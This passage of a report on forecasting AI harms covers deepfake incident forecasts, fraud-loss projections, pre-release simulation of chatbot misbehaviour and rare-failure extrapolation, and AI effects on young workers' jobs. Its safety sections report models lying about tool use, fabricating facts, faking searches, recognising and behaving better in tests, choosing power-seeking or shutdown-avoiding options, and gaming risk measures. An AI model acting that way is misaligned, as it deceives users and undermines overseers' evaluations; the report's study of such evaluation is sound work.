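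The paper attributes the shift to the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but the dates don't match. Its own appendix describes Roop as the tool behind a viral explosion in 2023, and FaceFusion also appears to date from that year. Programs released in 2023 can't have caused a shift in March 2022, and their release would be hard to reconcile even with a break in January 2023. The finding of a rise still holds, but its cause is unknown.

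The cause of the rise matters for separating present harm from future harm. If one or two new programs had caused it, a forecaster could expect similar jumps when comparable tools appear and little growth in between. If it came from wider use of older tools, or from fraudsters learning to profit from them, harm could keep growing without any new release.

### Three forecasts from the same counts

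Abraham and colleagues based their forecasts on the monthly counts, corrected for late reports, rather than the adjusted risk. They projected these counts for the twelve months from October 2025 using three standard methods, each with a 95% interval.

ARIMA gave 8.8 incidents a month, with an interval of 5 to 12. It predicts each month's change from the previous change and the latest forecasting error:

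Δy(t) = φ × Δy(t − 1) + ε(t) + θ × ε(t − 1)

Δy is the change in the count from one month to the next, ε is the part of a month's change that the model did not predict, and the fitted numbers φ and θ set how much influence Δy and ε have. Predicted changes soon shrink towards zero, so the forecast levels off. This amounts to assuming that the surge has ended and that incidents will settle at a higher level than before 2022.

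Prophet's forecast was 16.4 a month, with an interval of 12 to 21. The method fits a trend line whose slope can change at several dates, then extends the latest slope. It assumes that whatever drove growth from 2023 to 2025 will continue.

Gaussian process regression produced a forecast of 2.6 a month, with an interval of 0 to 6. The method fits a smooth curve, assuming that months close together have similar counts. Further from the data, the curve drifts back towards a default level. The forecast is close to 2.9, the average over all 103 months, most of which came before the surge. Abraham and colleagues describe this as a forecast that the peak has passed, but warn that the drift makes the method unreliable over long periods.

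Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if its method is right. The intervals from Prophet and Gaussian process regression don't overlap, so at least one of them had to be wrong. The widest single interval spans 9 incidents a month, while the three together span 21. A reader who saw only one of these forecasts could not have known how much of its precision came from the choice of method.

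The three forecasts average 9.3, which Abraham and colleagues offer as a central figure for planning, though they recommend preparing for several scenarios. Averaging is sensible when methods err in different directions, but two of these forecasts were well below the recent level of 13.2. Even the top of ARIMA's interval was below that level, so a simple continuation of the previous eight months was unlikely under the ARIMA model.

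### What the database has recorded since

Of the twelve months that ended in September 2026, seven (November 2025 to May 2026) are complete enough for a rough check. Judging by the titles and dates, Atherton's lists include about 77 deepfakes of real people from those seven months. That is an average of 11 a month, with a range of 6 to 20. Nine of the 77 come from the editor's search of Kosovo's press, and without them the average would be just under 10.

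Late entries will raise this figure, as they raised the database's yearly totals. Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day for incidents since 2021, with 97.7% reported within four months, but they seem to have measured the delay only to the first press report, not to the database entry.

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the AI Incident Database gained about 28 deepfakes dating from February to September 2025, the months just before the forecast. These additions raised the average for those months from 13.2 a month to about 16.7. If the count for November to May grows by the same proportion, it will end near 14 a month. Some of that growth has probably happened already, because the database has gained about 165 entries of all kinds since July.

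| Forecast | Incidents a month | 95% interval | Error if the result is 11 | Error if the result is 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | −2.2 | −5.2 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | +5.4 | +2.4 |
| Gaussian process regression | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | −8.4 | −11.4 |
| Average of the three | 9.3 | none given | −1.7 | −4.7 |
| No change from February to September 2025 | 13.2 | none given | +2.2 | −0.8 |

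The forecast of a decline has failed, because even the incomplete count is nearly twice the upper limit of that forecast's interval. It is not yet clear whether ARIMA or Prophet is more accurate, because their intervals meet at 12 a month and seven more deepfakes from those months would raise the average to 12. The no-change baseline is as accurate as ARIMA against the lower figure and more accurate than every other method against the higher one.

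A different definition of "deepfake" could also move the result across that line. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents in 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes, or about 15 a month. That is closer to Prophet's forecast, but the count covers only the first three of the twelve forecast months and may use broader criteria than Abraham and colleagues did. Forecasters have to fix the definition before the forecast period begins. Otherwise, someone could claim success for almost any result between 10 and 16 incidents a month.

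Like other incident counts, these forecasts don't measure the size of each loss. A cloned voice cost a playschool owner in India about $1,080, while an employee in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of her colleagues.

### Fraud losses in dollars

In 2024, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte projected that generative AI could enable fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32% a year, but its totals imply 34%.

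The projection starts from the 26 types of fraud tracked by the FBI's centre for internet crime. Deloitte's specialists scored each type by how much generative AI could help the criminals, then assumed growth rates for each type up to 2027. They did this for a conservative, a base and an aggressive scenario of how readily criminals would adopt the technology. The specialists drew on both past trends and their own judgement to set the growth rates, and the published explanation doesn't include the scores or the rates.

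Deloitte does not state which scenario produced the $40 billion, but elsewhere it says fraud could cost "as much as" that amount, which suggests the figure is at the upper end of its range. The only published figure tied to a scenario is for email fraud that uses generative AI, which Deloitte expects to reach $11.5 billion in 2027 in the aggressive scenario. Criminals who broke into or imitated business email accounts took about $2.7 billion in 2022, in 21,832 recorded cases. If the two figures cover the same kind of fraud, losses would also grow by about 34% a year.

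The main difficulty is the starting figure. The method does not separate fraud committed with AI from other fraud, so the $12.3 billion for 2023 appears to cover reported losses of every kind. Steady growth to $40 billion would put losses at about $16.5 billion in 2024, $22 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026. The FBI's yearly totals can show whether fraud as a whole is growing that fast. But even a perfect match would not show that AI was responsible, because losses were already rising each year before criminals had these tools.

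A later projection from the same research centre at Deloitte covers scams in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves. It uses complaints to another agency, the Federal Trade Commission. In the baseline scenario, losses rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year, which is less than half the growth rate in the earlier projection. The two projections cover different frauds, so neither can be used to check the other, but a reader looking for "Deloitte's forecast" for American fraud could find either rate.

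### How much of the loss is due to AI

To find AI's share, a forecaster has to estimate how much fraud there would have been without AI. Suppose losses reach $40 billion in 2027. If they would otherwise have stayed at $12.3 billion, AI accounts for $27.7 billion, or 69% of the total. If they would have grown by 16% a year anyway, AI's share is about 44%, and at 25% a year it is a quarter. Deloitte's projection contains no estimate of growth without AI, so it is compatible with all three shares.

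It is hardly easier to work out how much of the harm in an individual case is due to AI. The employee in Hong Kong might not have sent the money without seeing a deepfake of her chief financial officer on the call, so most of that loss can probably be attributed to AI. But swindlers sold false investments long before deepfakes, and some people who fell for a fake celebrity would also have fallen for a well-made website. Atherton lists 007TG, a purportedly AI-powered service reportedly used by scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds. Attributing all $75 million to AI would assume that the networks could have stolen nothing without it.

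A better estimate would compare similar scams with and without AI, and measure how many people each one reached, how many paid and how much they lost. AI can help a scam reach more people by making messages cheaper, and get more of them to pay by making messages more convincing. Separating these effects would also help forecast future losses. Cheap copied tools have already made mass impersonation possible, and halting new models would not reverse that. But new models could still add a great deal to future losses if a large part of those losses depends on more convincing fakes.

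## Predicting how often a new chatbot model will misbehave after release

Unlike the deepfake tools of 2028, a new chatbot model usually exists for some time before its release, so its developer can run it and count its failures in advance. But a test may contain only a few thousand prompts, far fewer than a popular chatbot answers, and the prompts that researchers write are often unlike those that users send. OpenAI makes its tests more realistic by replaying real conversations with the new model. To predict failures too rare to appear in a small test, researchers at Anthropic have extrapolated from the near-failures that do appear.

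### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation. The researchers randomly pick user messages from recent conversations with the model already in service. For each message, they delete everything that came after it in the conversation, and the new model writes the next reply.

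An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They write fixed grading instructions for each item on the list. Another AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, follows the instructions and flags replies that contain misbehaviour. If it flags 20 replies out of 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The researchers leave the forecast unchanged from then on. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

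The method predicts how often the grader will flag misbehavior. A grader that misses half of all lies before release will probably miss half of them afterward too, so the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate.

Models often recognise a test and may behave better during one, which is another reason to use real conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests.

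The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its products, and leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

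### How well the simulation predicted GPT-5.4

The main test was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts just before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes from 12 to 26 March. Both sets of forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, though the second came after the release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team ran the simulation only in retrospect.

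The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which cover nine kinds of forbidden content and use prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories that changed this much, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

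The simulation's lead over the hard prompts, 92% to 54%, is less impressive when broken down. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation gets 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts 7. If smaller changes are also counted, the scores are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blind test of GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right and the hard prompts got two.

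Predicting the actual rate proved harder. The table compares the simulation with the no-change baseline, which here is GPT-5.2's real rate.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | No-change baseline | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
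| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the methods over all 20 categories, Williams and colleagues used a standard score for probability forecasts:

Score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, K is the number of replies flagged out of N, and a lower score is better. The simulation did not beat the baseline assumption that nothing would change (p-value 0.66). It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

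The result depends heavily on two common behaviours. The simulation's average would have been better than the baseline's if fabricated facts were excluded, and much worse if lying about tools were excluded. A test of 20 categories is therefore too small to show that either method is better.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Those are the changes a developer most needs to know about, but nobody can tell before the release which categories will have them. The comparison also favors the simulation, because the baseline is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11. A developer could instead look at the categories where the simulation predicts a large change. In the published figures, its forecast was at least 1.5 times higher or lower than GPT-5.2's real rate in eight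 categories, and it was more accurate than the baseline in four of them.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change baseline. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

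The simulation may predict whether a rate will rise or fall better than it predicts the rate itself, because an error common to both models' simulated rates cancels out when they are compared. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both below the observed rates of 56.0 and 63.4. A forecaster could multiply GPT-5.2's observed rate by the simulated change (36.5 ÷ 37.6) to get a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the observed rate. This correction improves the forecast in four of the nine categories for which Williams and colleagues published the necessary figures. In the other five, it makes little difference or makes the forecast worse.

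The simulation's rates were closer to the observed rates than those based on hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they found and corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had copied as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured their own method, and to their credit they published the results with and without the corrections.

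### Where the errors came from

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it more than tripled.

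To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. The users' messages then came from the right period, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to these conversations with its replies to the older ones, which isolated the effect of changes in what users wrote. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

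They suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it. That is plausible, but only another blind forecast can show whether the fix works. When the conversations took place also matters, because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's updates to the chatbot's hidden instructions may explain part of this variation.

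Testing is harder when a model uses tools. It can do real damage by editing files or sending requests over the internet, so the researchers cannot let it work on live systems during a test. For coding agents, they had another AI model invent the tools' responses, giving it access to the original files and records of earlier responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI employees. A third model, asked to tell real work from simulated work, chose the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real work.

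OpenAI has since applied deployment simulation to GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. This forecast will test the method only when OpenAI compares it with how Astra behaves in real use. Ordinary coding work would also include few situations like the cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

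The method cannot detect very rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A chatbot that writes a billion replies a day would show a behaviour at that limit 5,000 times a day. Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than this to be detected. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind, but Williams and colleagues claim only that it would have caught one occurring more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. In a retrospective check, an audit of simulated replies from GPT-5.1 found calculator hacking, which was new at the time and fairly common.

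### Forecasts from public conversations

People outside OpenAI cannot replay its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, published with users' consent. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. Their predictions of how often the models would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

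*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined forecasts of how often five OpenAI models would misbehave after release. It found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they would rarely show whether a new model is better than the last.

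The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Yet these old conversations, written before calculator hacking existed, brought out that behaviour in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use.

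Outsiders also cannot usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. Hiding it raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four developers by their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated test of misbehaviour. This agreement does not show that either ranking reflects behaviour in real use, because each developer keeps private the data needed to check. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the results for GPT-5.4 for the same reason.

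### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. In this example, the probability of complying is one in 10,000. Researchers can estimate this probability for every test query, even if the model refused each one when asked once. The highest probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

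A larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can never imply a probability above 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share should fall roughly along a straight line:

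log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a line. For many kinds of data, the share of values above a high threshold shrinks by about the same factor with each equal step up. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

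To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

log(1 ÷ n) = aψ + b

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The score then converts back into a probability:

p = e^(−e^(−ψ))

The paper's formula has log n − b where this derivation gives log n + b, so the paper appears to have the sign of b reversed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later paper that uses the method, gives b the same sign as this derivation.

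Suppose tests show that the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

| Share of queries | n | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
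| Top 0.01% | 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by 1.5, so a pocket calculator is enough. If b had the printed sign, the last row would be 99.6%. Jones and colleagues probably made the sign error only in the text, because forecasts that far off could not have matched their data.

If users send each of the 100,000 queries once, the same line implies about a 12% chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour. This is higher than the chance from the worst query alone because many slightly less dangerous queries add to the risk.

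The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second measured probability were one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would fall to 0.6%. If it were one in 5,000, the forecast would rise to 3.9%.

### How accurate the line is

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of these models before safety training, all of which Anthropic has since replaced. They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had another model write 100,000 queries for each. In most tests they measured the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than collecting thousands of answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

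The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, which is more than 3,000-fold. A developer has no way to tell whether a given forecast is one of these large misses.

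A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. This difference matters more for safety than the average error does, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

A more realistic experiment used repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would get such an answer more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions, like those a business might write for its chatbot, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage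 points on average. Developers most need a forecast when the model has not favoured the bad choice under any instructions in the test. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecasts.

### Later tests of the straight line

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real users' prompts from the part of WildChat marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

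One danger is that the tail may curve away from the line beyond the tested range. The other is a rare kind of prompt that the test does not include. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a trick that the model is especially vulnerable to. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing the trick, while a million real queries will include about 100 that use it. If the test misses it, even a line that fits the test results well describes only ordinary queries.

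This may also explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show that chance errors in the fit tend to push the forecast up. Also, all the queries on a given question came from one model following one instruction, so they probably included fewer unusual kinds of query than real users' messages do.

As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its worst failures lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 and otherwise barely changed the model. They warn that a model trained on a risk measure may learn to lower the measure without becoming safer, for example by misbehaving later in its reply.

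*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the computation needed to measure elicitation probabilities. It shows that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 313 harmful requests once each, 1.6% of them produced a harmful answer. When it answered each 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one.

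To avoid collecting so many answers, they alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the alteration:

Estimated probability = the average, over all sampled answers, of h × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the direct method. Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case risk for queries outside their test, and report accurate results. However, they found that a harmless rewording can change a query's probability of producing a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so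 a test set needs many versions of the same request.

### From misbehaviour to harm

A forecast of harm needs the harm rate, and the misbehaviour rate is only one part of it:

Harm rate = misbehaviour rate × share of misbehaving replies that lead to harm

Deployment simulation estimates the misbehaviour rate, and the developer knows the exposure, but hardly anyone has measured how often misbehaviour leads to harm or how severe that harm is. At GPT-5.4's observed rate of 5.2 per 100,000, a billion replies would include about 52,000 that reinforce a user's delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The study doesn't follow the users, so it can't show how many of them became ill, lost money or hurt themselves. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for self-harm conversations also count bad answers instead of injuries.

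Like incident counts, misbehaviour rates don't measure severity. Calculator hacking was nearly three times as common in GPT-5.4 as forbidden sexual content involving minors, but most people would consider the hacking far less serious.

Because the grader assesses one reply at a time, it can miss harm that builds up over weeks. A user may come to depend on a chatbot through hundreds of messages that each seem acceptable. In early trials by Williams and colleagues, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the trials measured misbehaviour rates, not what happened to users.

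For dangerous knowledge, the elicitation probability is the chance that the model reveals a particular fact. Whether that fact helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows, can find elsewhere and is able to do. Harm can also occur without misbehaviour, for example when a fraudster asks for a polite business email and the chatbot writes one that breaks no rule.

### Models that do not exist and users who adapt

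Deployment simulation and the straight-line fit both require a finished model that researchers can run. Running GPT-5.4 gave OpenAI a forecast for the second and third weeks after its release. A forecast for 2028 would have to cover models that don't exist yet, and the rates of past models show no steady trend to extend. Hateful content per 100,000 replies went from 11.4 in GPT-5 to 38.0 in GPT-5.1, 17.8 in GPT-5.2 and 39.0 in GPT-5.4, all within about seven months.

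Both methods also assume that people will keep asking the same kinds of things. This assumption caused little error in the GPT-5.4 test, but GPT-5.2 was only about three months older and people used the two models in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on the result when a new model has substantially new abilities or tools. Forecasters cannot learn from old conversations what users will attempt once a chatbot can, for example, manage their bank accounts.

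Attackers deliberately change their queries, so harmful answers can become more common after release even if the model stays the same. In the worked example, the line implies an average of about 0.13 harmful answers per 100,000 queries, and the query at the top 0.001% produces a harmful answer 1.7% of the time. If people shared that query online until it made up one in every 1,000 queries, 100,000 queries would include 100 copies of it and produce about 1.7 harmful answers, roughly 13 times the original forecast. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest updating the forecast continuously after release, using the queries people actually send.

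## Young workers' jobs: telling early effects of present AI from later ones

AI can reduce employment even when it works as intended. A firm whose chatbot answers correctly may hire fewer graduates, and nobody records the vacancies it never advertises. Economists therefore have to infer the loss by comparing jobs that AI could affect with jobs it probably couldn't. They look mainly at young workers, because a firm can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone.

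### Payrolls, exposed occupations and age

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using an earlier study's ratings of how far language models could automate each occupation's tasks. They tracked employment in each group by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

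Across all ages they found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure comes from dividing one by the other:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, while young people were leaving those jobs no faster than before.

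The 19% is how far young people's employment in exposed jobs fell short of where it would have been if it had grown by 10%, as it did in less exposed jobs. It isn't the share of young people who lost work to AI. If some took less exposed jobs because they couldn't find exposed ones, they added to that 10% and made the gap look larger. Employment of the whole age group fell by 1.9%. If employment in exposed jobs would have fallen by the same percentage without AI, the shortfall is about 9%.

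The best evidence that AI played a part comes from comparing how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference shrinks with age, and collaborative use was not associated with slower growth.

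Other evidence makes the size of the effect doubtful. In a sample going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves the fall to 9 points. The larger figure is right if education matters mainly because AI is good at what colleges teach, and the smaller one if something else hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The most exposed occupations had also gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since, so part of the fall since then only reversed the earlier gain.

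The decline may also be smaller outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree most for education, health and public administration. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), which uses government employment records, also finds a decline. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

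### Remote work as the rival cause

Remote work spread shortly before generative AI did, and in many of the same occupations. It could hurt beginners because they need more supervision and learn by watching senior colleagues (The Irish Times, *What if remote working not AI is to blame*, 2026).

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations, regions and firms with different exposure to AI and to remote work, before and after the change. When they analysed the two separately, exposure two standard deviations higher to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one regression, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI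 shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how delicate this separation is. Let A be the effect of AI exposure measured alone, R the effect of remote work measured alone, and ρ the correlation between the two exposures. The effect of AI with remote work held constant is then:

AI effect = (A − ρR) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The table uses an invented correlation of 0.8 and gives all effects in percentage points.

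| AI alone | Remote work alone | AI, with remote work held constant | Remote work, with AI held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| −4.6 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.8 |
| −5.4 | −4.6 | −4.8 | −0.8 |

Every figure in the first two columns rounds to 5, yet the harm can be attributed almost entirely to either AI exposure or remote work. A very large sample reduces chance error, but it does not correct a slightly inaccurate measure of exposure. If researchers measure remote work more accurately than they measure AI exposure, they will tend to attribute the effects of both to remote work.

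Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment for remote work in ADP's data, which reduced the relative decline only from 18 to 15 points. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the only cause.

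The timing suggests that AI was not the original cause. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that juniors' share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have contributed to it later. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), the Stanford researchers now acknowledge that meaningful effects of AI may not have begun until 2024.

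Deming also suggests that remote work made routine office work easier for AI to do by turning it into digital tasks that a machine can read. If he is right, some jobs disappeared only because both changes happened, and researchers cannot use a regression to attribute those losses to either change alone.

### What graduate unemployment leaves out

A paper by Fairlie and Wu looks at unemployment instead of jobs. It found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates, according to Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment. It doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to write software but now works in a café, or who has gone back to university, doesn't count as unemployed.

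*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that show how much the choice of measure matters. In the second quarter of 2026, 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed, but 42% were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree. Many graduates were underemployed before chatbots, so the 42% doesn't measure harm from AI either. ADP's records show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, but they don't show what the others are doing instead.

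The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, and cites this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. This argument depends on non-graduates having little exposure to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap within occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

### Why use comes before economic effect

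According to the Census Bureau's business survey, about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* gives the survey's earliest figure, 3.7% in September 2023, though the survey question seems to have been narrower then. With so few firms using AI in 2023, it's hard to see how AI could explain much of a gap that had opened by then. But large firms may have adopted AI earlier, and the survey's headline figure counts a firm of ten people the same as one of ten thousand.

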